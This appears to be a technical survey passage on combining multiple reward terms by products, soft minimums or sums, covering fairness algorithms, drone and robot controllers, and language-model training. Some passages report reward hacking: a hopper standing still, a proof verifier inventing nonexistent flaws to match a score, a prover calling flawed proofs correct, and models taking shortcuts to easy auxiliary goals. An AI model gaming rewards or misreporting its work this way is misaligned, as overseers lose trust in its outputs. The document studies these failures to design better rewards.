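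### Why a per-step product is still an ordinary reward

The per-step product depends only on the current situation and action, so it is an ordinary reward, and standard algorithms can train on it unchanged. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the per-step product doesn't rank policies by their separate returns. It rewards meeting the goals at the same time, which the separate averages don't measure. For example, a policy that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same average scores as one that stays at (0.5, 0.5), but their per-step products are 0 and 0.5.

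The rewards for drones and simulated human figures in earlier sections multiply the goals at each step. Researchers who study multi-objective learning more often apply their formulas to averages, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021). Results for one method therefore may not hold for the other. When the agent gets a single reward per episode, as REINVENT does for each finished molecule, the per-step and per-episode products are the same.

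A per-step product still lets good steps make up for terrible ones, because the agent sums the products over time. A robot that scores (1, 1) for half an episode and (0, 0) for the other half averages 0.5. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to replace the sum over time with other rules, including the minimum, by changing how standard algorithms update their estimates. The minimum would suit a task in which one bad step ruins the whole episode.

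### Why a per-episode product needs memory

Suppose an agent has already earned (0, 10) on two goals and can choose a future worth (1, 1) or one worth (10, 0). The first future has the higher product on its own, 1 compared with 0. Adding the past rewards gives totals of (1, 11) and (10, 10), with geometric means of about 3.3 and 10, so the second is much better. Peng and colleagues use this example to explain why ordinary algorithms fail here. Those algorithms assume that the best way to continue from a given situation doesn't depend on what the agent has earned so far.

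An agent that doesn't remember past rewards can lose nearly all of the achievable product. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of *n* users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives 1 to every user except one it chooses. An agent that remembers who received the first reward leaves that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and the product is 1. An agent without memory chooses correctly with probability 1/*n*, and a wrong choice leaves one user with 0, which makes the product 0. Its expected product is therefore 1/*n*, or 0.5 with two users and 0.1 with ten.

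Kim, Suh and colleagues supply the memory by adding each goal's running total, along with the time, to what the agent observes. If *W* is the product, the reward at each step is then the amount by which *W* rises:

$$W(\text{total so far} + \text{new reward}) - W(\text{total so far})$$

The increases in the product at each step add up to its final value, so rewarding each increase turns the per-episode product into an ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the set of situations is fixed. In the three-slot taxi task, the first ride in A leaves the product at 0 and earns nothing, and the later ride in B raises it to 1 and earns the full reward. The agent has to learn that the unrewarded first ride was necessary.

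The running totals also multiply the number of situations the agent has to learn about, and longer tasks make this worse. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older rewards less weight, which keeps the memory bounded however long the task lasts. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) adds that people often judge fairness during a process, perhaps at regular intervals, as well as at the end. A designer therefore has to decide what period the product should cover, because a delivery service that treats every district fairly over a year could still ignore one of them for months.

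Maximizing the product of averages doesn't require this memory, but the best policy may have to act at random, as in the coin tosses above. The agent also can't judge an action by its local results alone, because the value of a little more care depends on the policy's average level of care.

### The best per-episode policy is hard to compute

When the goals are the interests of different people, economists call the equal-weight product *Nash social welfare*, after Nash's bargaining rule. Fan and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard to find a policy that even comes close to the highest expected Nash welfare.

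The proof converts the problem of dividing indivisible items among people who value them differently into a learning task. At each step, the agent gives one item to one person, who earns a reward equal to the value they place on it. Each deterministic policy then produces a division of the items, and its per-episode product is the Nash welfare of that division. Computer scientists had already shown that maximizing Nash welfare in this setting is *APX-hard*, meaning that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation better than some fixed accuracy. The learning task must be at least as hard, even though nothing in it happens by chance.

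The product of averages avoids this difficulty. A coin toss in effect splits an indivisible item, because each person gets half of it on average. Efficient algorithms can find the policy that maximizes this product when the number of situations is small enough to list.

### Welfare Q-Learning

Fan and colleagues also offer a practical method, Welfare Q-Learning. It adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of the future return for every action in every situation. Their table stores a separate estimate for each goal. Each episode runs as follows:

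1. The agent sets a running total of rewards to zero for every goal.
2. It usually picks the action with the highest product of running totals plus estimated future returns, and occasionally picks one at random to explore.
3. It observes the reward on each goal and the new situation.
4. It finds the action in the new situation whose estimated future returns have the highest product, ignoring the running totals.
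5. It moves the table entry for its previous action part of the way towards the observed rewards plus the discounted estimates from step 4.
6. It adds the discounted rewards to the running totals and returns to step 2.

The agent uses the past to choose actions in step 2 but ignores it when learning in step 4. The table therefore estimates what would happen if the agent forgot the past from the next step on. Fan and colleagues treat these estimates as a rough lower bound on what the agent can achieve and don't claim that the resulting policy is the best.

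They claim to prove that the table settles on fixed values, but the argument has a gap. It relies on every update bringing any two tables closer together, which fails when two actions nearly tie. Suppose the two possible next actions have values (4.01, 1) and (1, 4) in one table, and (4, 1) and (1, 4.01) in another. No entry differs by more than 0.01, but the first table's update uses (4.01, 1) and the second's uses (1, 4.01), so the updated entries can differ by about 3 before discounting. The method may still settle in practice.

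In Fan and colleagues' own tests on a taxi task, Welfare Q-Learning achieved the highest Nash welfare of the methods they compared, and the second-highest total reward. A weighted sum had the lowest Nash welfare, because no choice of weights made the taxi serve every group. A version of Welfare Q-Learning that ignored the running totals did worse than the full method on both measures. In a second task, the agent collected gold, gems and swords. With a weighted sum, it neglected swords, and when the researchers raised a sword's value to 50, it collected swords and neglected gems. The same change hardly affected the balance that Welfare Q-Learning achieved. Welfare Q-Learning learned more slowly as the number of goals grew.

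### A guarantee that works for a few goals

Peng, Tian and Fain, who had all worked on Welfare Q-Learning, later found an algorithm with a guarantee, called Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI). It requires the probability that each action leads to each new situation. RAVI works backwards from the end of the episode. With no steps left, the value of any set of running totals is their product, or the result of whatever other formula the designer has chosen. With one step left, the algorithm tries every action for each combination of situation and running totals, and records the best. It then does the same for two steps left, and so on. It rounds the totals down to a grid with spacing α to keep the number of possible totals finite.

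For any sufficiently smooth formula and any desired accuracy, a fine enough grid guarantees a policy within that accuracy of the best. The running time grows with the square of the number of situations, in proportion to the number of actions, and by a factor of $(T/\alpha)^d$ for *T* steps, *d* goals and a grid spacing of $\alpha$. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, that factor is 10,000 for two goals and 10 billion for five. This exponential growth is consistent with the hardness result, whose proof lets the number of people grow. A related algorithm by the same researchers first explores to learn the probabilities and has a similar guarantee.

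Products aren't smooth near zero, where the geometric mean is very steep. If the totals are 100 and 0, raising the second by 0.0001 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.1. Peng and colleagues illustrate their guarantee with a smoother formula that adds 1 to each total and sums the logarithms. But after adding 1, a total of zero no longer makes the product zero. In their three-slot taxi example, (3, 0) gives 4 × 1 and (1, 1) gives 2 × 2, so ignoring neighbourhood B ties with serving both neighbourhoods.

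In their experiments they added 0.00000001 instead and used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires. The table shows the average Nash welfare in a larger taxi task of 100 steps:

| Goals | RAVI | Welfare Q-Learning | Taking turns | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.56 | 5.34 | 6.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 2.80 | 3.46 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.18 | 0 | 0 |

"Taking turns" means following the best policy for one goal for a fixed time, then the best policy for the next. With two or three goals, taking turns beat Welfare Q-Learning, but it had the advantage of knowing the probabilities, as did RAVI. With five goals, it scored 0. RAVI had the highest Nash welfare throughout, but taking turns did better when the score was the minimum of two goals, averaging 4.07 to RAVI's 3.00.

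### Multiplying estimates of the future

El Mabsout and colleagues built a training algorithm for Fulfillment Priority Logic that multiplies estimates of each goal's discounted future return. A neural network called a critic estimates each return, again multiplied by 1 − γ to keep it between 0 and 1. The algorithm combines these estimates using the designer's formula and adjusts the policy to raise the result.

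This is close to a product of averages, but the algorithm recomputes it in each situation. It allows turn-taking, since a policy that alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has estimates near 0.5 for both goals at every step. It also allows an action that sets one goal back briefly to improve the balance later. Unlike a product of averages, it penalises a coin toss once the coin has landed, because the estimates are then (1, 0) or (0, 1). But it counts only future rewards, so after earning (0, 10) the algorithm would still choose a future of (1, 1) over one of (10, 0).

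It also depends on the critic's accuracy. Critics tend to overestimate, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate often picks one whose estimate is too high. Overestimating every action by the same amount does no harm when there is a single goal, but in a product it can change the agent's priorities. Suppose the true values are 0.7 for speed and 0.1 for care, with equal weights. A unit of care is then worth seven units of speed. If the critic estimates care at 0.7, a unit of care seems worth only one unit of speed, so the agent no longer prioritizes care over speed.

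El Mabsout and colleagues counter the bias by training the critic partly to match the returns the agent actually received. After each episode, they calculate the discounted return that followed each step. These returns come from earlier policies with random exploration added, so they tend to be too low, which offsets the overestimation.

They tested the correction on a simulated one-legged hopper, after weakening a standard safeguard that keeps a critic's training targets stable. After 38,000 steps, the average error on the scale from 0 to 1 was 0.627 without the correction and 0.146 with it. Giving the correction more weight lowered the error only to 0.138. An error of 0.146 is still larger than the true value of care in the example above. El Mabsout and colleagues list the sensitivity to overestimation as a limitation and note that the correction adds another setting to tune.

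## What happened when robots were trained on products

In the quadrotor study, Mysore and colleagues trained drone controllers in simulation, using a product as the reward, and a pilot flew them on a real racing drone. The controller reads how fast the drone is turning and how fast the pilot wants it to turn, then sets the power of its four motors, about 730 times a second.

### From a five-part sum to a product

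Neuroflight, an earlier system from the same research group, used a reward that was the sum of five terms. A one-unit drop in tracking error added 1 point. Low motor use while on target added up to 1,000, and a sudden change in a motor's signal subtracted up to 100. The penalties for exceeding a motor's limit and for switching a motor off during a turn each had a coefficient of a billion, so exceeding the limit by 1% subtracted 10 million points. Of the dozens of agents trained in simulation, only one was controllable on the real drone, and its motors overheated.

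Mysore and colleagues replaced the sum with the geometric mean of three scores. The tracking score falls linearly from 1 at no error to 0 at an error of 300 degrees per second. The smoothness score falls as the motor signals change more between steps. The thrust score falls as the signals move away from 34% of full power, roughly what the drone needs to hover. Some scores reach zero more easily than others. A motor at full power still scores 0.34 for thrust, so even with all four at full power, the thrust score lowers the reward by only about 30%.

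The table shows the test flight results, with errors in degrees per second and current in amps. A PID controller, the standard non-learning method, corrects errors by a fixed formula.

| Controller | Roll error | Pitch error | Yaw error | Overall error | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 6.68 | 4.54 | 3.80 | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Best Neuroflight agent | 6.26 | 5.42 | 3.87 | 5.19 | 22.87 |
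| Agents trained on the product | 6.01 | 4.52 | 2.64 | 4.20 | 5.86 |

The evidence for a difference between the old and new agents is much stronger for current than for tracking. The new agents' overall error had a spread of ±1.14, so the old agent's 5.19 would not be unusual among them. But the old agent's current exceeded their average by more than five times their spread of 3.10. Every new agent was fit to fly, and training one took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours.

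The agents' observations and training commands changed along with the reward. Neuroflight's agents observed only the tracking error and how it had changed. The new agents also observed the drone's current rotation and their own last motor command, which they need to keep the next command close to it. In training, Neuroflight's simulated pilot commanded a fixed rate of turn for a few seconds, while the new one varied its commands continuously. Mysore and colleagues report no drone experiment that changed only the reward, so we can't tell from the flights how much of the improvement came from multiplying.

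The new agents still favoured yaw (turning the nose left or right), sometimes at the expense of roll and pitch, and a large yaw command could jolt them both. Their yaw error was 32% lower than the Neuroflight agent's, but their roll error was only 4% lower. The product couldn't balance the three axes because they shared one tracking score. Separate scores might have helped, although yaw was also the most accurate axis for the other two controllers.

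An error of 7 degrees per second, about the average in simulation, gets a tracking score of 0.98. With every score that high, the choice of formula matters mainly early in training or when one score drops sharply.

### Sums against products on four simulated tasks

Mysore and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on four standard tasks: Half Cheetah (a two-legged runner), Ant (a four-legged walker), Acrobot (a two-part arm that must swing upright) and Pendulum. They used each of three algorithms to train agents on either a sum or a product of the goals, then scored every agent on both. The table gives averages and spreads.

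| Task and algorithm | Summed reward, trained on sum | Summed reward, trained on product | Multiplied reward, trained on sum | Multiplied reward, trained on product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, DDPG | 2,273 ± 195 | 1,659 ± 161 | 656 ± 40 | 696 ± 23 |
| Half Cheetah, PPO | 1,875 ± 374 | 1,435 ± 220 | 602 ± 60 | 644 ± 44 |
| Half Cheetah, SAC | 949 ± 482 | 1,260 ± 186 | 234 ± 217 | 606 ± 67 |
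| Ant, DDPG | 1,687 ± 285 | 1,543 ± 37 | 766 ± 29 | 785 ± 3 |
| Ant, PPO | 362 ± 606 | 198 ± 31 | 303 ± 302 | 563 ± 26 |
| Ant, SAC | 1,300 ± 226 | −138 ± 39 | 743 ± 39 | 197 ± 6 |
| Acrobot, DDPG | 463 ± 65 | 649 ± 97 | 36 ± 33 | 154 ± 31 |
| Acrobot, PPO | 462 ± 53 | 514 ± 44 | 22 ± 8 | 101 ± 18 |
| Acrobot, SAC | 513 ± 47 | 736 ± 20 | 31 ± 2 | 180 ± 5 |
| Pendulum, DDPG | 298 ± 26 | 349 ± 12 | 69 ± 16 | 100 ± 5 |
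| Pendulum, PPO | 287 ± 19 | 312 ± 2 | 76 ± 7 | 76 ± 1 |
| Pendulum, SAC | 416 ± 6 | 405 ± 7 | 120 ± 1 | 116 ± 2 |

Product-trained agents varied less in 19 of the 24 comparisons, and by the researchers' count, the variation fell by more than half in 13 of those. The 24 comparisons aren't independent, because each group of agents appears twice, once for each way of scoring. Two of the 19 come from Ant with SAC, where the product-trained agents were consistent because they all failed.

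When scored on the summed reward, sum-trained and product-trained agents each won six of the 12 contests. With DDPG and PPO, the sum-trained cheetahs scored higher by running faster, but they used more power and pushed more joints to their limits. Whether that is a fault depends on what the owner wants. When scored on the multiplied reward, product-trained agents won nine of the 12 contests.

SAC failed on Ant when trained on the product, but Mysore and colleagues found that it also failed when they rewarded it only with the 0-to-1 score for forward progress, so they blame that score rather than the multiplication. Training on one score at a time is a useful way to tell whether the problem is a score or the formula that combines them. SAC did well on the original sum, which used a differently scaled progress term. A designer who switches to a product has to convert every term to a score,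 and here that conversion seems to have broken training.

PPO had trouble on Ant too, but with the sum, where two thirds of its agents got stuck. The spread of 606 suggests that the others did very well. A designer might therefore prefer the sum here if they can train ten agents and keep the best, but the product if they can train only one.

Acrobot is the fairest test, because it is the only task where both methods used identical scores without tuned weights. Agents trained on the product did better with all three algorithms, even when measured by the summed reward. Two of Acrobot's four goals are for its two parts to move slowly, so a motionless hanging arm earns half of the maximum sum. The agents trained on the sum may have gotten stuck there, though the researchers say only that they settled in poor solutions.

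### A hopper that earned its reward by standing still

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Its standard reward gives 1 point per step for staying upright, adds the forward speed and subtracts a small penalty for effort, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points. El Mabsout and colleagues found that agents trained without Fulfillment Priority Logic, the language that joins goals with "and" and "or", often learned to just stand still.

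The specification for Hopper uses "and" to combine speed in every limb with low torque in every joint. It gives a motionless hopper a score of 0.000038. After 48,000 training steps, agents trained with the logic averaged 2,289 on the standard reward over ten runs, compared with 750 for agents trained without it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the "and", because the goals changed as well. The specification has no bonus for staying upright, so a hopper can't collect reward just for standing. A fairer test would average the same speed and torque scores instead of joining them with "and". That average would still give a motionless hopper about half the maximum for using no torque, so the "and" probably explains part of the difference. The "and" may not have been a product, though, because El Mabsout and colleagues used an exponent of −1 (the harmonic mean) as well as 0 in their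 experiments.

They also measured how quickly their training algorithm learned, using each task's standard reward. On a simulated moon lander, their algorithm reached a reward of 200 in 20,000 steps. CrossQ, a recent algorithm designed to learn from little experience, took 36,000, and DDPG, which theirs is based on, took 128,000. On Hopper, their algorithm reached 2,000 in 27,400 steps, compared with 66,600 for CrossQ and 154,400 for DDPG. On Pendulum, it needed about half as many steps as CrossQ.

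These figures measure the combined effect of several changes. The algorithm combines corrected estimates of each goal's return and adjusts how much it explores according to recent performance. The algorithms it was compared with learned from the standard reward without these additions. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's final performance is lower, so its advantage is greatest when experience is limited and training has to stop early.

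Two of their specifications explicitly weight one score by squaring it. Pendulum squares the angle score, and Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, squares the distance score. Squaring one of two scores gives it two thirds of the total weight. They report that without the squaring, Pendulum agents would still learn to balance, but more slowly, because the agents would act more cautiously.

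### Adapting a drone in flight

In their later drone work, *Anchored Learning*, El Mabsout and colleagues multiplied two estimates of future reward, one from simulated flight and the other from real flight. An adjustable exponent on the simulated estimate sets how strongly the controller retains what it learned in simulation.

The simulated estimate is meant to prevent forgetting. During tethered tests, the researchers mostly gave the drone gentle commands, below 50 degrees per second. Controllers that adapted to this experience alone could no longer follow commands above 100 degrees per second, and their errors grew until they lost control. When controllers adapted using the product, errors stayed within a controllable range.

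After 15 rounds of adaptation in free flight, the drone's average current had fallen from 13.7 to 7.24 amps. Its average tracking error rose slightly, from 12.55 to 14.13 degrees per second, although better tracking was one of the main aims.

El Mabsout and colleagues also compared a sum with a product in simulation, training six agents on each. The terms were the estimated return and penalties for jerky control. The agents trained on the sum varied widely, even after the researchers searched extensively for good weights. Those trained on the product learned faster, varied much less, and did as well or better on tracking error and motor use. This comparison is closer to a direct test than the flights are, although the researchers had to turn the penalties into scores before multiplying them.

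The same work casts some doubt on how easily others could repeat the original quadrotor result. When the researchers moved to newer software, none of the versions of PPO they tried matched the old one, even with the same network design and a full search over its settings. One version learned to run the motors at full power all the time, which still earned some reward because most of the commands in training were small.

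### Legged robots with multiplied penalties

Designers of walking robots often want one main task and a long list of good habits, such as smooth movements and low torque. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, multiplied the task reward by an exponential of the penalties:

$$R = r_{\text{task}} \times e^{0.02 \, r_{\text{aux}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is a positive reward for moving and turning at the commanded speeds, and $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the negative total of the penalties. An $r_{\text{aux}}$ of −35 halves the reward.

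The researchers worried that large penalties would lead the robot to abandon its task or end the episode early. Suppose a clumsy step receives a task reward of 0.5 and penalties of 0.7. If the penalties are subtracted, the step's reward is −0.2, so a robot that expects many such steps does better by falling over and ending the episode. If the penalties instead multiply the task reward by $e^{-0.7}$, the step's reward is about 0.25, and the robot always gets more reward by staying on its feet.

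This reward is only partly a product of goals. As with other exponential scores, the penalties trade against one another at a fixed rate, and the rewards for moving and turning are added together. A robot that isn't following its commands gains little by moving smoothly, because the penalties have hardly any task reward to reduce.

Margolis and Agrawal trained the robot only on flat ground. An operator who adjusted its gait could then get it to climb stairs, crouch under obstacles and withstand shoves. They credit this to training many gaits in one controller. They don't compare the multiplied reward with a summed one.

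*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies a score for low energy use and torque by a pass/fail survival term. On its own, the energy score would be highest for a robot that never moves. But to survive, the robot has to keep its centre of mass close to a reference trajectory, so the reward is highest when it follows that trajectory with as little energy and torque as possible.

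### Soft minimums in fusion, sums in animation

Controlling a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets, also means meeting several goals at once. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap* cites this field as one where designers already combine goals in a structured way. The formula they use is a soft minimum, though, rather than a product. *Wasserstein Policy Optimization* (2025), which includes a tokamak task, uses it to combine rewards from several simulated tasks:

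$$R = \frac{x_1 e^{\alpha x_1} + x_2 e^{\alpha x_2} + \dots}{e^{\alpha x_1} + e^{\alpha x_2} + \dots}$$

This is an average of the scores *x* that gives the lowest scores the most weight when α is negative. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) explains that an α near zero gives the agent some signal about every goal, but a more diluted one.

*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) sets α to −5. Its reward scores the plasma's boundary, its magnetic centre and the point where the boundary crosses itself. Each score falls from 1 at the target to 0.1 at an error of 8 cm, and the episode ends if the error exceeds 16 cm.

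If this project used the formula above, its agent could earn more by doing worse on its better goal. With α at −5, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to about 0.11, but scores of 0.5 and 0.1 combine to about 0.15, because lowering the better score also increases its weight in the average. Differentiating the formula shows that, at this α, the problem occurs whenever a score is more than 0.2 above the combined result. A product never rewards an agent for getting worse. For scores between 0 and 1, setting α between −1 and 0 also avoids the problem, but then a complete failure on one of two goals can still leave a reward of at least 0.27.

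In character animation, some researchers multiplied their scores in 2019, but sums are still used. *PARC* (2025) adds its scores, with a weight of 0.5 on matching the pose. *Beyond Kinematics* (2026) compares two systems for simulating muscle-driven movement, both of which use weighted sums. One weights its pose, velocity and root position terms at 1, 1 and 80, while the other uses 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) describes adding reward terms as common in robotics. It keeps the sum but learns a separate estimate of future reward for each term.

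### Signs that a product is failing

A reward that barely changes early in training is one warning sign. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* trains a simulated four-legged robot to place its arm at a target up to 2.5 metres away. The task reward multiplies scores for the hand's position, the hand's orientation and the body's distance from the target. The position score is exp(−error/σ). If σ were fixed at 10 cm, an error of 2 metres would score about two billionths, so walking closer would barely increase the reward.

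The researchers avoid this by using a larger σ when the error is large and reducing it in steps as the hand gets closer. On easy terrain, the trained robot ended up an average of 3.22 cm and 6.83 degrees from its targets. But each step down in σ also lowers the score at that distance. If σ drops from 1 metre to 25 cm when the error falls below 50 cm, the score drops from 0.61 to 0.14 and doesn't recover until the error is about 12 cm. A robot that couldn't get that close would score higher by staying half a metre away. If robots tend to stop at a particular distance from their targets, that is a reason to check the score curve.

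Another sign is a score that stays near 1 whatever the agent does. *Anchored Learning* gives the example of a drone that gets most of its experience while hovering. Its tracking is almost perfect all the time, so it can raise the reward only by using less power, and the best policy is to stop controlling the drone. The example uses a sum, but a product would have the same problem, because multiplying by a constant 1 changes nothing. The training data have to include situations in which the agent could fail at each goal.

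A balanced result can also be useless. El Mabsout and colleagues trained a pendulum to lean left, then adapted it to lean right while the product preserved its earlier training. The pendulum ended up standing straight, which met neither goal. They present this as a successful compromise, and it does show the product balancing two demands, but they warn that when simulation and reality differ too much, the same balancing could produce a controller that works poorly in both.

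When penalties make a reward negative, multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1 brings it closer to zero, which can encourage bad behaviour. The lunar robot's training method multiplies the whole reward by 1 − δ, where δ rises towards 1 as the robot breaks a safety limit. A step that earned 0.3 for the task and incurred a penalty of 0.8 would be worth −0.5 within the limits but 0 when δ reached 1, so breaking a limit would raise its reward. The researchers therefore rewrote every penalty as a positive score for good behaviour.

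A robot can score well on the multiplied goals and still do badly on something outside the product. When the researchers removed the lunar robot's softer safety limits, it tracked about as well as before, but it exceeded its knee torque limit 13.92% of the time, up from 0.006%.

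## What happened when language models were trained on products and gates

Most people who train language models on several rewards add them. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of training methods, describes a calibrated weighted sum as the usual way to combine goals such as correctness, format and safety into one number. A few teams have multiplied them instead, with results that depend partly on the training algorithm, which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

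### Scoring answers against each other

That algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It turns the reward $r_i$ of each answer in a group into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

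Multiplying pass/fail goals often gives every answer in a group the same score. If an answer has a 30% chance of meeting each of three independent goals, it meets all three with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. The probability that no answer in a group of eight meets all three is therefore 0.973⁸, or about 80%, and in that case the product gives all eight a score of 0. If the goals are added instead, the chance that all eight get the same total is about one in 600.

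Dividing by *s* also cancels any factor that the whole group shares. If two goals have equal weights and every answer scores 0.0001 on one of them, each product contains the same factor of 0.01, which the division removes from the advantages. A goal that every answer nearly fails therefore doesn't slow progress on the other goal, though it would under an algorithm that uses the raw product. Most software adds a tiny constant to *s*, so extremely small rewards still lose some of their effect. A shared score of exactly 0 still removes the signal, because every product is then 0.

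The same division can magnify trivial differences. If one answer in eight earns a reward and the rest earn 0, its advantage is about 2.65 whether that reward is 1 or 0.001.

### A proof checker that invented flaws

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used products as rewards to train a model to check mathematical proofs. The model, called a verifier, reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. Its first reward multiplied a pass/fail term for using the required format by 1 minus the gap between the verifier's score and an expert's.

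The product left a loophole because it did not measure whether the flaws a verifier reported were real. If a proof deserved 0.5 because of a gap in its last step, a verifier could report a nonexistent flaw in the correct first step, give the proof 0.5, and receive the full reward.

Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. They then multiplied its verdict into the reward:

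$$R = \text{format} \times \text{score accuracy} \times \text{meta-verification}$$

A verifier that gives a proof the correct score but invents flaws to justify it now gets no reward if the meta-verifier rates its analysis 0. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the training signal and these quality ratings, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly. Shao and colleagues didn't train a version that added the three terms instead of multiplying them, so the rise shows the value of measuring the missing goal but is little evidence about whether multiplying works better than adding.

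For the model that writes proofs, they mixed the two formulas. This model also has to assess its own proof, and its reward is

$$R = \text{format} \times (0.76 \times \text{proof score} + 0.24 \times \text{self-assessment})$$

The self-assessment term is itself a product of score accuracy and meta-verification. The next table compares this reward with a plain product of proof score and self-assessment, assuming the format is correct and the meta-verifier gives full marks.

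| Proof's true score | Model's own verdict | Mixed reward | Plain product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows matter most. A plain product gives a failed proof 0 whether the model admits the failure or claims success, so it would never reward honesty on a problem too hard for the model. With the sum inside the brackets, admitting the failure still earns more than claiming success. Before this training, Shao and colleagues had found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

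The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. No experiment separates the effect of the reward formula from the effects of the base model, the verifier and the large amount of computation used on each problem.

### Changing molecules without ruining them

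C-MORAL includes a comparison with averaging. Gao and colleagues gave a language model a drug molecule and asked it to improve the properties that fell short, leave the satisfactory ones roughly unchanged, and keep the molecule recognisable. Each task involved three to five properties, such as heart toxicity or the ability to enter the brain.

The reward is an equal-weight geometric mean of S-shaped scores. For a property that needs improving, the score is 0.5 at the target, and the curve is steeper when the required improvement is smaller. If the steepness is 5 divided by the required improvement, an unchanged molecule scores 0.007 and one that improves by twice the required amount scores 0.993. For a property that should stay stable, multiplying two such curves gives a plateau, with a score of about 0.99 in the middle of the permitted range and 0.5 at either edge.

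Training started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already learned the task from examples. The table gives results on combinations of properties close to those the model was trained on. Success means improving the properties that needed improving while keeping the others stable, and the strict version applies tighter conditions.

| Further training | Success (%) | Strict success (%) | Similarity to original |
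|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 14.4 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2 | 11.2 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 39.7 | 17.1 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean with S-shaped scores | 48.9 | 25.1 | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean made the model worse than no further training. It drifted to very different molecules, while the geometric mean kept similarity at its starting level. This is the strongest result in favour of a product over a sum in language-model training, but Gao and colleagues never tried the arithmetic mean with the S-shaped scores. Properties measured on a wide scale can dominate an average, whereas rescaling a property doesn't change how a product ranks molecules. Some of the 15-point difference may therefore come from poor scaling that the S-shaped scores would have fixed.

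The product was also not clearly better than another rule that emphasises the weakest goal. A version that standardised each property's scores within the group and combined them with a soft minimum reached 47.0% on Mistral. On a Llama model, it reached 43.4%, compared with 40.3% for the geometric mean. Because the same software predicted the properties in training and testing, some of the molecules may have improved only in that software's predictions.

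### A product for shopping recommendations

*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from a team at ByteDance, uses a weighted geometric mean to train a model whose architecture is similar to a language model's. The model outputs an ordered list of products, videos, livestreams and advertisements to show a shopper. For each request, it generates 32 lists, and a separate reward model predicts the clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases for each one.

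Before multiplying, the team rescales each prediction so that the worst of the 32 lists scores 0 and the best scores 1, then raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001. The weights are positive and sum to 1. If clicks had a weight of 0.25, the list with the fewest predicted clicks would have its reward multiplied by 0.1, even if all 32 lists were almost equally likely to attract clicks. This rescaling distorts rewards less with 32 lists than with two, because most of the 32 fall between the extremes, but a list's reward still depends on which other lists the model happened to generate with it.

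The nearest comparison with adding is GDPO, which sums standardised scores. Relative to the lists that the company's previous system had displayed, the reward model predicted these gains:

| Method | Clicks | Orders | Sales value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted geometric mean | 7.7% | 31.3% | 28.7% |
| GDPO | 14.9% | 25.2% | 10.5% |

The weighted product led to somewhat fewer clicks but more orders and sales. The team chose it for that reason, but notes that results varied too much over three days of testing to establish a ranking.

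Predicted gains were also a poor guide to real ones. A version trained with a single reward model had a higher predicted gain in sales value than the version trained with several (33.7% against 28.7%), but in a live test it raised sales per user by 1.41%, compared with 2.63% for the other version. The live test compared the whole new system with the whole old one, so the 2.63% can't be attributed to multiplying the goals. The team didn't include softer business preferences, such as variety, in the multiplication, but standardised them separately and added them with a weight of 0.1.

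### Why the easier goal can win

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison least favorable to the product. It studies training with a primary goal that is hard to meet, such as a correct answer, and an auxiliary goal that is easy to meet, such as a short answer. Both goals are scored pass/fail, by the terms $R_P$ and $R_A$.

They begin with a model small enough to analyse, in which the agent has three actions:

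- *Idle* meets neither goal.
- *Shortcut* always meets the auxiliary goal, and also meets the primary goal with probability η.
- *Solve* meets both goals with probability η. When it doesn't, it meets the primary goal alone with probability ρ, and otherwise meets neither.

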